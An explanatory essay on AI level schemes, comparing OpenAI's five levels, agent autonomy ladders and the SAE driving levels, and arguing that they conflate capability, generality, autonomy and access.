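# How AI level schemes mix capability, generality and autonomy

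## What do capability, generality and autonomy mean?

An AI level scheme is a published scale that sorts AI systems into grades, often numbered from zero or one up to five. Companies, researchers and regulators use these schemes to describe how far AI has come, compare systems, and decide which safeguards a system needs. Many follow the scale for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International, which runs from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the car needs no driver under any conditions. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) cites these levels as a precedent for its own scale of AI progress.

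AI systems now do many jobs besides driving, and anyone grading them can choose from at least three properties.

Capability is how well a system performs a given task, usually measured against skilled people. Some sources call it performance. For example, a pocket calculator is more capable at long division than any accountant.

Generality is how wide a range of tasks a system performs to a given standard. A family doctor is more general than a knee surgeon, but less skilled at treating knees. Almost any system looks general if the standard is low enough. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models already had general intelligence because they could take on so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues, who call capability "depth" and generality "breadth", replied that a model that does mathematics but isn't reliably right is not yet general enough.

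Autonomy is roughly how far a system operates without human involvement. A washing machine is more autonomous than a hair dryer because it can finish its cycle while its owner is at work, whereas someone has to hold the hair dryer.

### Three senses of autonomy

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that "autonomy" has two meanings in everyday speech. One is self-sufficiency, the ability to look after oneself, as when a person can live alone. The other is self-directedness, or freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region. Neither guarantees the other. For example, a region can run its own parliament and still depend on the central government for money.

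For AI systems, self-directedness has to be divided further, because what people allow a system to do often differs from what it does. Autonomy then has three senses. *Autonomous capability* is the ability to complete long or open-ended tasks without help, whether or not anyone allows it. *Permitted autonomy* is how much people let a system do without approving or supervising it. *Exercised autonomy* is how much the system actually does without human involvement.

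*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, draws a parallel with employment, where someone may be able to do a job alone and still need approval first. A junior accountant, for example, might be able to close the month's books unaided. If her firm requires a partner's signature on every entry, she has the autonomous capability but not the permission. If the partner tells her to go ahead and she keeps phoning him for approval, her exercised autonomy falls short of what he permits. If she files the accounts without the signature he asked for, her exercised autonomy exceeds what he permits.

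The same gaps exist in machines. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers because failure would have cost too much.

Exercised autonomy is harder to determine from a specification, because someone has to watch the system at work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated it for Claude Code, the company's programming agent, by timing how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stretch lasted around 45 seconds. This measure is rough, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a faster model does the same work in less time and so looks less autonomous. Anthropic also describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user and the product, rather than a fixed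 property of a model. That description is right for permitted and exercised autonomy, but it is much less obviously right for autonomous capability.

### Working alone as a skill

Finishing a long job without help is a skill, and testers can measure it much as they measure any other. They set tasks, leave the system alone, and count how many it completes. The evaluation group METR does roughly this. It estimates that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long customers leave the model unsupervised or how long the model takes to finish.

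Autonomous capability is a kind of capability, and much of the confusion about level schemes starts here. If "autonomous" means able to work alone, the sentence "more capable systems are more autonomous" is almost true by definition, since the ability to work alone is part of what people mean by a capable system. If it means left to work alone, the sentence is a claim about how people treat their machines, and it could easily be false. The mistake is to accept the sentence in the first sense and then use it as evidence of how closely people supervise these systems.

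One way to distinguish the senses of autonomy is to ask what it would take to raise the rating. Raising autonomous capability requires a better model or better software around it, whereas raising permitted autonomy may only require changing a setting.

Published definitions differ on whether autonomy is an ability. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, treat it as one, the capacity to operate without external guidance. In the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), autonomy is how independently an agent acts, and an agent that often pauses for approval has little of it, however skilled it may be. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, are closer to the glossary. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user.

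A scale can even switch from one sense to another between adjacent levels. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of AI agents that send email, run commands and manage files, places its agents on a six-level autonomy scale that Mirsky proposed in 2025. An agent at Mirsky's Level 2 carries out well-defined sub-tasks by itself. An agent at Level 3 can also recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand control to a person. This is a valuable skill, but an agent that has it will presumably hand over more often than one without it. The Level 3 agent may well do less by itself, and so have less exercised autonomy, than the Level 2 agent.

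### Access, and some loaded terms

A fourth consideration is access, meaning the tools, accounts, data and networks through which a system can affect anything. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute transactions worth millions of dollars. The two advisers might give equally good advice.

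Access is separate from permitted autonomy, though the two are easy to confuse because people set limits on both. A bank clerk who holds a key to the vault but may open it only with a colleague present has access without autonomy. An agent that may run all day unsupervised, but whose only tool is a calculator, has autonomy with hardly any access. Limits on access restrict what a mistake can affect, while limits on autonomy give someone a chance to catch it first. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has a separate glossary entry for what an agent can reach, which it calls "action space". *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a January 2026 announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), also names autonomy and access to tools and data as two powers for organisations to limit.

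Some of the field's most common terms blur these distinctions even without a scale. An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that takes actions through tools in pursuit of a goal. This definition doesn't specify how closely people watch the system, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds "with little to no human oversight" to its own. Read strictly, this would mean that a coding agent stops being an agent when its user requires it to get approval for its actions. People usually contrast agents with tool AI, which answers or assists when someone uses it but does not pursue goals on its own.

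The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) is ambiguous in the same way. It means AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions differ on whether the AI must also be autonomous. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The older usage that the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised requires only that a machine can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. If a forecast uses the older sense, a reader who has OpenAI's definition in mind will assume a good deal of autonomy that the forecaster may not have meant.

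### Ladders and profiles

A ladder is a scheme that places every system on one ordered list of levels. Each level is supposed to have more of the same property than the level below it, though the steps need not be equal, so Level 4 need not have twice as much as Level 2. Ladders for AI run into difficulty because they need a single property that all the levels share. Bradshaw and colleagues found this difficulty within autonomy alone, because a machine can be low on self-sufficiency and high on self-directedness in the same situation.

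In a profile, a system gets a separate rating on each of several axes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who draw up such profiles, rate a Waymo self-driving car above the chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy and below it on generality. A single ladder of levels would require someone to decide which of the two systems ranks higher overall.

The table below gives rough profiles of five systems. The autonomy column covers both permitted and exercised autonomy, which are the same in all five cases. The ability to work alone counts as capability.

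| System | Capability | Generality | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Middle | Low | High |
| Protein-structure predictor | High | Low | Low |
| Question-answering chatbot | Middle | High | Low |
| Coding agent that asks before every action | High | Middle | Low |
| The same coding agent, running unattended | High | Middle | High |

The thermostat gets a middle mark for capability because a patient person with a thermometer and a switch could keep a room just as warm. It gets a high mark for autonomy because it runs all winter with nobody near it. This may look generous, but Bradshaw and colleagues use the thermostat to make exactly this point: even a very simple machine can seem autonomous if its task is narrow enough. (They add that a home thermostat would not cope outdoors in Antarctica.)

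The protein-structure predictor is a system like Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which works out a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Morris and colleagues judge that it does this better than the world's top scientists. It does nothing else, and it runs only when a scientist gives it a sequence. The chatbot dates from 2022, when chatbots could discuss almost any subject but were often wrong. The best current models would rate high on capability. The coding agent writes software as well as a skilled programmer and can take on most programming jobs, but little else.

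The two coding-agent rows differ only in autonomy. The model, tools and accounts are the same, but someone has changed a setting. In Claude Code, for example, users must manually approve each action by default, but Anthropic found that newer users turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. The scenarios in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a study of how people judge AI's part in causing an outcome, also raise an AI system's autonomy without changing its generality or the complexity of its goals.

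One of the five systems in the table clearly outranks another if it rates at least as high on every property and higher on at least one. Only four of the ten possible pairs pass this test. The unattended coding agent outranks the supervised coding agent, the protein predictor and the thermostat, and the supervised agent outranks the protein predictor. The order of the other six pairs depends on how much weight each property gets. For example, whether a thermostat ranks above a chatbot depends on how much autonomy counts relative to generality. Anyone who puts all five systems on a single scale has to choose these weights, and the resulting level numbers don't show what was chosen.

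If capability, generality and autonomy each have three grades, there are 27 possible profiles. Suppose each level of a single scale must be higher than the last on at least one property and lower on none. The scale can then include at most seven profiles, from low on all three properties to high on all three, and at least twenty profiles have no level of their own.

How much a single rating leaves out depends on how closely capability, generality and autonomy rise together in real systems. If a system that gains capability also gains generality, and its owners soon let it work alone, one number leaves out little and is easier to remember than three. If the properties don't rise together, two systems that need quite different safeguards can end up on the same level.

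## Which well-known AI ladders mix the three?

One can find out what a ladder measures by asking what a system would need to climb each step. It might need more skill, a wider range of tasks, less human involvement, more access, or just more copies of itself. The answer stays the same throughout a consistent ladder, but it changes at nearly every step on several well-known AI ladders.

### OpenAI's five levels

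Probably the best-known ladder comes from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In July 2024, its leaders showed employees five levels for tracking progress towards AI that outperforms people. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving* described the scale as a work in progress. The last column in the table below is an analysis of each step and is not part of OpenAI's scale.

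| Level | Name | What the AI can do | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation | |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools | Skill |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days taking actions for a user | Access, and the ability to work alone |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with innovations | Skill |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organisation | Scale and breadth |

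The step from chatbots to reasoners is one of capability. Both answer questions in conversation, but a reasoner gets harder ones right.

The step to agents adds no skill of that kind. An agent that spends three days booking venues and chasing invoices might never meet a problem that needs a doctorate. It does need access to accounts and tools, and the autonomous capability to keep going for days without losing track of the job. The description leaves open whether anyone approves its actions. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* notes that none of OpenAI's levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. Axios has a point, even though the scale has agents in the middle, because an agent whose user approves every action for a week still fits Level 3.

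The scale returns to skill at Level 4, innovators, which doesn't require longer stretches of work or less supervision than Level 3. How much skill it requires depends on the wording. Bloomberg's article describes AI that comes up with innovations, while the OpenAI document quoted by Axios describes AI that can "aid in invention". A protein-structure predictor, for example, aids invention with hardly any autonomy.

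Level 5 adds scale, which is not capability, generality or autonomy. It probably adds generality too, since even a small business such as a bakery has to keep accounts as well as bake.

### Do the levels have to come in this order?

Soon after the news came out, the researcher David Manheim argued that these are five distinct applications or outcomes rather than levels, with no good reason to expect them in the order listed. Many people work as agents for someone else but couldn't do what we expect of a person with a doctorate, and many grocery stores, taxi companies and factories have no PhDs on staff. Similarly, an AI system might be able to run an organisation but not innovate, or innovate but not work alone for several days. Manheim thought nobody could tell which of these combinations OpenAI's next major model would show. He suspected that the levels were mostly marketing, meant to suggest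 that the company's systems would develop predictably.

Existing grocery stores operate without invention or doctoral-level reasoning, so doing an organisation's work doesn't logically require either. But AI might still reach doctoral-level reasoning first, if companies find it easier to build a good reasoner than a good shopkeeper.

Some of Manheim's readers thought that levels would merge. One expected Levels 3 and 5 to arrive almost together, because a language model already has superhuman speed and recall and would be a superhuman agent as soon as it could work over long periods. The same reader saw a looser link between Levels 2 and 4. Another argued that non-routine reasoning probably requires agent-like behaviour, and that coordinating an organisation of AI copies takes much the same ability.

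If the reader who paired the levels is right, OpenAI's scale alternates between two shorter ladders from level 2 onward. Reasoners (level 2) and innovators (level 4) differ in how hard a problem they can solve, while agents (level 3) and organisations (level 5) differ in how large a job they can carry through.

### The scale as a forecast

The best defence of OpenAI's scale is that it never had to measure a single property. A company may just want to tell its staff and investors which products it expects to build, and in what order. A chart of childhood milestones can usefully list walking before reading because children usually learn them in that order, even though they are different skills. On this view, the scale succeeds if its order was right, which can be checked against the record from 2024 to 2026.

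Reasoners came first, as expected. OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, and chief executive Sam Altman placed it at Level 2 and expected it to lead quickly to Level 3, according to Maginative's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path*. By December the company had previewed a successor, o3, and Altman spoke of the "next phase" of AI (Goldman, 2024, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*).

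The arrival of agents is harder to date. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote in mid-2025 that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived that year, and that systems with novel insights would probably follow in 2026. He had earlier predicted that agents might join the workforce in 2025 and materially change what companies produce, and OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had given booking hotel rooms and filling out paperwork as example tasks. Newport thinks this didn't happen, as the title of his *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* suggests.

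Both could be right, because programmers were using coding agents in 2025. But Level 3 requires several days of action. If that means work that would take a person several days, METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, supports Newport.

Innovators arrived no later than September 5, 2026, when OpenAI's agents finished solving the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The next day, OpenAI announced that it had a system able to do research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Agents therefore came about a year before innovators on the looser reading of Level 3, but at almost the same time on the stricter one. The stricter reading lends some support to Manheim's doubts about their order.

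So the forecast did fairly well, though it wasn't a hard test. OpenAI already believed it was close to Level 2 when it drew up the scale, which left only three levels to put in order, and a random guess would have had a one-in-six chance of being right. OpenAI also had some control over the result, since it decides what to build next. The order holds only for systems built on language models, because Google DeepMind's AlphaFold was aiding scientific discovery before ChatGPT existed.

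Even if the scale correctly predicts that agents usually come before innovators, a safety inspector can't tell from a system's rating as an innovator whether it can also act as an agent.

### Which level fits 10,000 agents?

The Navier–Stokes result is a good test of how well the scale works as a rating. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company divided agents into groups and set them to work on this and other open problems. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. The group that found the answer had roughly 10,000 agents running at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to write the proof in a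 form that a computer could check.

The system could arguably be placed at three of the five levels. It worked for nearly four days, which fits an agent, and produced new mathematics, which fits an innovator. It also closely resembles an organisation, because its 10,000 AI agents divided the job among themselves.

People did most of the managing, which weakens the case for an organisation. OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. When a smaller group settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to the others. In a human organisation, executives and department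 heads would do these jobs.

Scale is also an awkward measure of progress. In the smaller group, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours. If 10,000 agents are closer to Level 5 than 100 agents are, OpenAI could move up its own ladder by spending more money. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an estimate by Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI that the computing cost several million dollars.

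Level 4 fits best, although Quanta Magazine reports that the agents' proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had stacked infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down, but the outside force on the fluid was too irregular to meet the terms of the prize problem. The agents found a way to keep the force smooth. Mathematicians also build on each other's work, so relying on earlier work is no reason to deny that the agents innovated.

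But a reader who sees "Level 4" will assume that the system has passed Level 3 and can therefore take actions on a user's behalf. In this project it had almost no opportunity to do so, because OpenAI kept the agents isolated and monitored, with a stored copy of the internet instead of the real one. A profile would record very high capability, a long job with some human steering, and little access, while "Level 4" covers only the capability.

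### The Charter's definition of AGI

OpenAI's Charter sets separate conditions for autonomy, capability and generality in its definition of AGI. The systems must be "highly autonomous", and they must "outperform humans" at "most economically valuable work".

The Charter's definition of AGI includes "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify which kind of autonomy. OpenAI more likely meant the ability to work alone than permission to do so. Under the second meaning, a law that required human approval for every action could stop a system from being AGI without changing the system.

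"Outperform humans" is a condition on capability, but it doesn't specify whether the AI has to beat an average worker or the best one. Morris and colleagues think the definition best matches their "Exceptional AGI", which performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They had to leave out the word "autonomous" to place it there, because their levels rate only capability and generality.

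"Most economically valuable work" is a condition on generality that weights tasks by what people pay for. Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. They also worry that the definition implies deployment, because a system creates economic value only once someone uses it. The law might, for example, forbid a system from doing a job it is technically able to do.

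Joining the three conditions in one definition is reasonable, since a company may care only about systems that meet all of them. But the definition is less useful for describing progress. A system that lacks only autonomy and one that lacks only breadth are both "close to AGI", even though the first might work under constant supervision and the second might run unattended all day.

The Charter's definition of AGI doesn't fit onto OpenAI's ladder either. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked whether AGI was supposed to arrive at Level 5, at Level 4, or at some future Level 6. An AI system that ran a taxi company by itself would do the work of an organisation, as Level 5 requires, but it wouldn't be AGI, because driving and dispatching taxis is a small part of the economy. And since most paid work involves no invention, a system could in principle meet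 the Charter's definition without reaching Level 4.

The question had financial consequences because, under OpenAI's terms in 2024, its board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point.

OpenAI has not always included autonomy in its descriptions of AGI. A 2024 version of its web page *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". A system could fit that description and still act only when asked. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone but does not define AGI.

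### From intern to researcher

OpenAI has also set milestones named after jobs. The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, predicted on a livestream in autumn 2025 that OpenAI would have AI working at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and AI doing more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern milestone. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI plans to have an "automated AI researcher" in 2028.

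In an interview transcribed in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguishes the intern from the researcher by how long a system can work autonomously and how specific its instructions have to be. Both criteria concern autonomous capability. A researcher who can work for a month on a vague question is better at working alone than an intern who needs a precise task every few days. So by his account, the job titles form a consistent two-level ladder.

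The Decoder adds scale and breadth to the description, reporting that the 2028 system will consist of many agents and will independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics and other subjects. According to OpenAI's own announcement, the automated researcher will work under human supervision, though "independently" might suggest otherwise.

People also read "intern" as a level of skill. When a reporter from The Information asked about progress towards an automated intern, Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, replied that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks. That comparison is about usefulness and leaves out how long GPT-5.6 can work before someone has to step in.

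Job titles are easy to understand because skill and independence tend to grow together over a human career. An intern knows little and is closely supervised, then gets more independence as she learns. An AI system can have an expert's knowledge and still need as much supervision as an intern. OpenAI's figures from the first part of 2026 suggest something like this. When its agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of those tasks involved at least one human intervention. The company's researchers also still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

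### Ladders for AI agents

Several researchers have drawn up ladders specifically for AI agents, usually modeled on the levels of driving automation, which are based on how much of the driving a person still has to do. Huang's *Levels of AI Agents* (2024) has six levels, like the driving scale, but ranks agents by what he calls "utilities and strongness" rather than by autonomy alone.

His L0 has tools but no AI. L1 uses AI that follows hand-written rules. L2 replaces the rules with a system that learns by imitation or by trial and error, and adds reasoning and decision-making. L3 is built on a large language model, with memory and the ability to reflect on its own work. L4 adds autonomous learning and generalisation, and L5 adds a personality and collaboration with other agents.

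Up to L3, each step mainly changes how engineers build the agent. These levels follow the history of AI techniques fairly consistently, but a newer technique doesn't guarantee a better system. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind Go program that Huang gives as an example of learning by trial and error, would be at L2. A clumsy assistant built on a language model would be higher, at L3, even though Morris and colleagues rate AlphaGo's play at or above the 99th percentile of skilled people. L4 has more to do with generality, since an agent that generalises can handle new tasks. L5 concerns personality, which has nothing to do with capability, generality or autonomy. Huang doesn't consider how closely a person supervises the agent at any level, so his ladder has little in common with the driving scale beyond the numbering.

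Huang drew on an earlier ladder from *Personal LLM Agents* (2024), a survey of AI assistants that run on people's own devices. The ladder has five "intelligence levels". Up to L3, the assistant gets better at planning but acts only on command. At L4 it starts to offer help without being asked, and at L5 it represents its user in complex affairs. Taking the initiative is a form of autonomy, and turning off an assistant's suggestions doesn't make it less intelligent.

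More recent ladders have the same problem. *Data Agents* (2026) sorts agents that work with databases into six "autonomy levels". At L2, an agent gains access to databases and other tools. At L3, it can put together a whole sequence of data-processing steps under supervision, and at L4 it no longer needs supervision. This leaves little autonomy to add at L5, so that level is about inventing new methods. The scale therefore tracks access at L2, the ability to work alone at L3, human involvement at L4 and skill at L5.

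### A ladder that is mostly consistent

The most consistent of these ladders comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. Its chief executive, Reavis (2026), proposed six levels of autonomy as a draft for discussion in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*. Reavis wanted companies to match their safeguards to how much they let an agent do.

At Level 0 the AI gives information or advice and people carry out every action. At Level 1 it can act, but a person approves each action first. At Level 2 the person approves a whole plan, and at Level 3 the AI makes decisions within limits the person sets. For example, the AI might approve expenses of up to $1,000 and pass larger ones to a manager. At Level 4 it works across a broad area while people watch for anything unusual. At Level 5 it can set its own goals and perhaps modify its own behaviour.

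Each step from Level 1 to Level 4 changes how much autonomy the agent is permitted. A company could move one coding agent through these levels in an afternoon by changing its settings, without improving the model. Level 4 also widens the area in which the agent works, but the company grants that permission too.

The two ends are less consistent. The step from Level 0 to Level 1 gives the AI access, the means to act. The step to Level 5 combines permission to choose goals with self-modification, which also requires ability. Reavis doesn't think any business should deploy a Level 5 system today and includes the level for completeness. This is common. Lassiter and Bent note that classifications of AI agents include fully autonomous agents even though none are yet in operation. With no real system to check against, the person drawing up the scale can fill the top level with whatever seems most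 advanced to them. Huang's top level included a personality, the top level in *Data Agents* was invention, and OpenAI's was an organisation.

Reavis says an agent's level of autonomy isn't enough to determine how risky it is, because "capability matters enormously". His examples show that by capability he means something closer to access. He compares an agent that handles easily reversible actions with one at the same level that makes financial transactions, and the second needn't be more skilled than the first.

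He also asks whether one system could be at Level 3 for some actions and Level 1 for others. It clearly could, just as an employee may order stationery freely but need a signature to hire someone. In that case, each level describes a permission for one kind of action, and the system has no single level.

The next table roughly places the five systems from the previous section on three of these ladders. The OpenAI column uses the shorter wording of the levels that Axios quotes, and the Reavis column treats the thermostat as AI.

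| System | OpenAI | Huang | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | None | L1 | Level 3 |
| Protein-structure predictor | Level 4 | None | Level 0 |
| Question-answering chatbot | Level 1 | L3 in part | Level 0 |
| Coding agent that asks before every action | Level 3 | L3 | Level 1 |
| The same coding agent, running unattended | Level 3 | L3 | Level 3 or 4 |

Only Reavis's ladder separates the two coding agents, because only his depends on who approves what. It also puts the thermostat above the supervised coding agent, which is reasonable for a scale of permission, since nobody approves each of a thermostat's decisions. The protein-structure predictor is near the top of OpenAI's scale but at Level 0, the bottom of Reavis's. His Level 0 therefore doesn't mean primitive AI, since the predictor outperforms the world's top scientists at its task.

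## What did other fields learn from ranking automation on one scale?

Engineers rated machines on numbered scales long before chatbots existed. *INSYTE*, by Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, traces the practice back to factory equipment in the 1950s and undersea robots in the late 1970s. It finds single scales today in shipping, farming, medicine, mining, rail and space. INSYTE is a scheme with eight axes, so its designers have some stake in finding fault with single scales. These fields have had decades to discover what a level number leaves out, and some of their experts have tried to do without one.

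### Ten levels for an undersea robot

In 1978, MIT engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten ways for a person and a computer to share control of an undersea robot. The table below follows a shorter wording that Sheridan published in 2000 with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the computer tells the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person, without help | The person | |
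| 2 | The person, from a full list of options | The person | The options |
| 3 | The person, from a shortlist | The person | The shortlist |
| 4 | The person, with one option recommended | The person | The recommendation |
| 5 | The computer, if the person approves | The computer | Its plan, before acting |
| 6 | The computer, unless the person objects in time | The computer | Its plan, before acting |
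| 7 | The computer | The computer | What it did, always |
| 8 | The computer | The computer | What it did, if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer | The computer | What it did, if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer, ignoring the person | The computer | Nothing |

Up to Level 4, the computer gives more and more help with the decision. At Level 5 it also carries out the action, but only if the person approves. At Level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects. From Level 7 to Level 9 the computer decides and acts in the same way, and only the reporting changes.

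This scale also mixes properties, though all of them concern how a person and a machine divide the work. A company that turned off an AI agent's notifications would move it from Level 7 to Level 8 without changing anything the agent does. There is some reason to count that as a rise in autonomy, because someone who hears nothing is unlikely to step in, but the change requires no engineering.

The ten levels don't measure skill or range. Level 10 would fit both an excellent robot pilot and a badly programmed lift that ignores its buttons.

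Sheridan later helped to split the scale in a 2000 scheme, which Porter and colleagues describe. It separately rates how far a system automates gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, tracks nearby aircraft and works out that the pilot should climb, but on most aircraft the pilot still carries out the climb. The system is highly automated on the first three functions and hardly at all on the fourth.

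### What changes at each driving level

Many AI ladders imitate the driving levels defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard better known as J3016. The table below shows who does what at each level.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Coping with a failure | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
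| 0 | No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Car | Car | Person, when the car asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Car | Car | Car | Limited conditions |
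| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

The first two steps change who works the controls, while the step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes who must watch the road. At Level 2, the car steers and keeps its speed, but the driver has to look out for hazards such as a cyclist swerving into the lane. At Level 3, the car watches the road, and the person may do something else while staying ready to take over. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) gives the example of a feature that drives in heavy motorway traffic.

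At Level 4 the car also handles its own failures, for instance by pulling over. The ISO/SAE text's example is a feature that works in one marked-out city centre. A Level 4 car already needs no supervision inside its area, so the step to Level 5 changes only where the car can drive. In the terms used for AI, this step is closer to generality than to autonomy.

SAE International defines the levels by the roles that designers intend for the person and the system, regardless of what either actually does. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver. If someone falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 2 car, the car's exercised autonomy rises sharply but its level stays at 2. The levels also don't measure how well the car drives, so a Level 4 car that brakes late and scrapes kerbs remains at Level 4.

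Suppose a driverless taxi works only within one city, while a private car has a Level 2 system that steers on most of the country's roads as long as its owner watches. The taxi has more autonomy but can drive in fewer places. A passenger who can't drive needs the taxi, but it can't take anyone to a village fifty miles away. The scale puts the taxi two levels higher because it ranks systems first by supervision and only then by where they work. The levels don't show which of the two would drive better on the same street.

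Strictly speaking, a driving automation level describes the feature that is switched on, not the car, so one car can be at Level 3 in a motorway jam and Level 1 on the road home.

The driving standard lists "autonomous" and "self-driving" as deprecated terms, yet some designers of AI scales cite its levels as a model for "levels of autonomy."

The current edition of J3016 dates from April 2021. It replaced the June 2018 edition and kept the six levels, according to Open Road Law Blog's *SAE Updates J3016 Standard for Automated Driving Systems with More Clarity* (2021). SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists clearer wording on the difference between Levels 3 and 4 among the chief revisions. The standard was already seven years old, which suggests that this distinction is hard to draw even for specialists who agree on the task. The ISO/SAE version is also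 current, though under review.

### Plus signs, a minister and a ship

Porter and colleagues collect several signs of problems with single scales. One is that the car industry has started using labels such as "Level 2+" and "Level 2++", which they attribute to regulatory uncertainty about Level 3. A "2+" system is presumably better than an ordinary Level 2 system but still needs its driver to watch the road. The official J3016 levels have no way to show that difference, so the industry added a plus sign, which J3016 doesn't define.

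Porter and colleagues also cite a UK government minister who told Parliament, during debates on the bill that became the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act, that the SAE levels "lack the precision needed for technical standards". That is a fair complaint about using the levels to specify equipment, but it doesn't show that they are useless in law. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that some US states have put the levels in legislation.

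Their example of the name "Autopilot" for a Level 2 system is weaker evidence, because the problem came from the marketing. Research they cite found that the name makes people more confident in a system's safety than they have reason to be. But the level was correct, and a buyer who looked it up would have learned that the driver has to keep watching.

Cars and ships show that a level number is meaningless without the name of its scale. A Level 3 car relies on a person to take over if something goes wrong, but a Level 3 ship on one maritime scale does not. That difference alone isn't a flaw in either scale. AI has the same problem, since a coding agent that asks before every action is at Level 3 on OpenAI's ladder and Level 1 on Reavis's.

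The scales differ in what they measure as well as in how they number their levels. Porter and colleagues find that some scales treat a system as more autonomous if it makes decisions without people, some if people have less to do, and others if it can operate for longer. Some scales consider how hard the task is but not the surroundings, and others do the reverse.

### Why the Pentagon's advisers rejected levels

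The US Department of Defense paid for many studies of "levels of autonomy" for drones and other unmanned vehicles. A task force reviewed them for the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon levels.

A system can be at several levels of automation at once. A surveillance drone might hold its course by itself while one person points the camera and another approves each change of route. The division of work can also change during a flight, since a drone that cruises unaided may need a pilot to land it. A single level for the whole drone would be wrong for some of its functions during most of the mission.

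Another problem, in the Board's view, is that levels suggest discrete grades of intelligence, like school years. The Board sees autonomy as a continuum, running from complete human control to light supervision of a computer that does most of the work. Sheridan offered his levels as a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment, but the Board thinks planners misread them as a development plan in which each level was harder to build than the last. The ten levels suit that purpose poorly, because a programmer could get from Level 7 to Level 8 by deleting a line of code.

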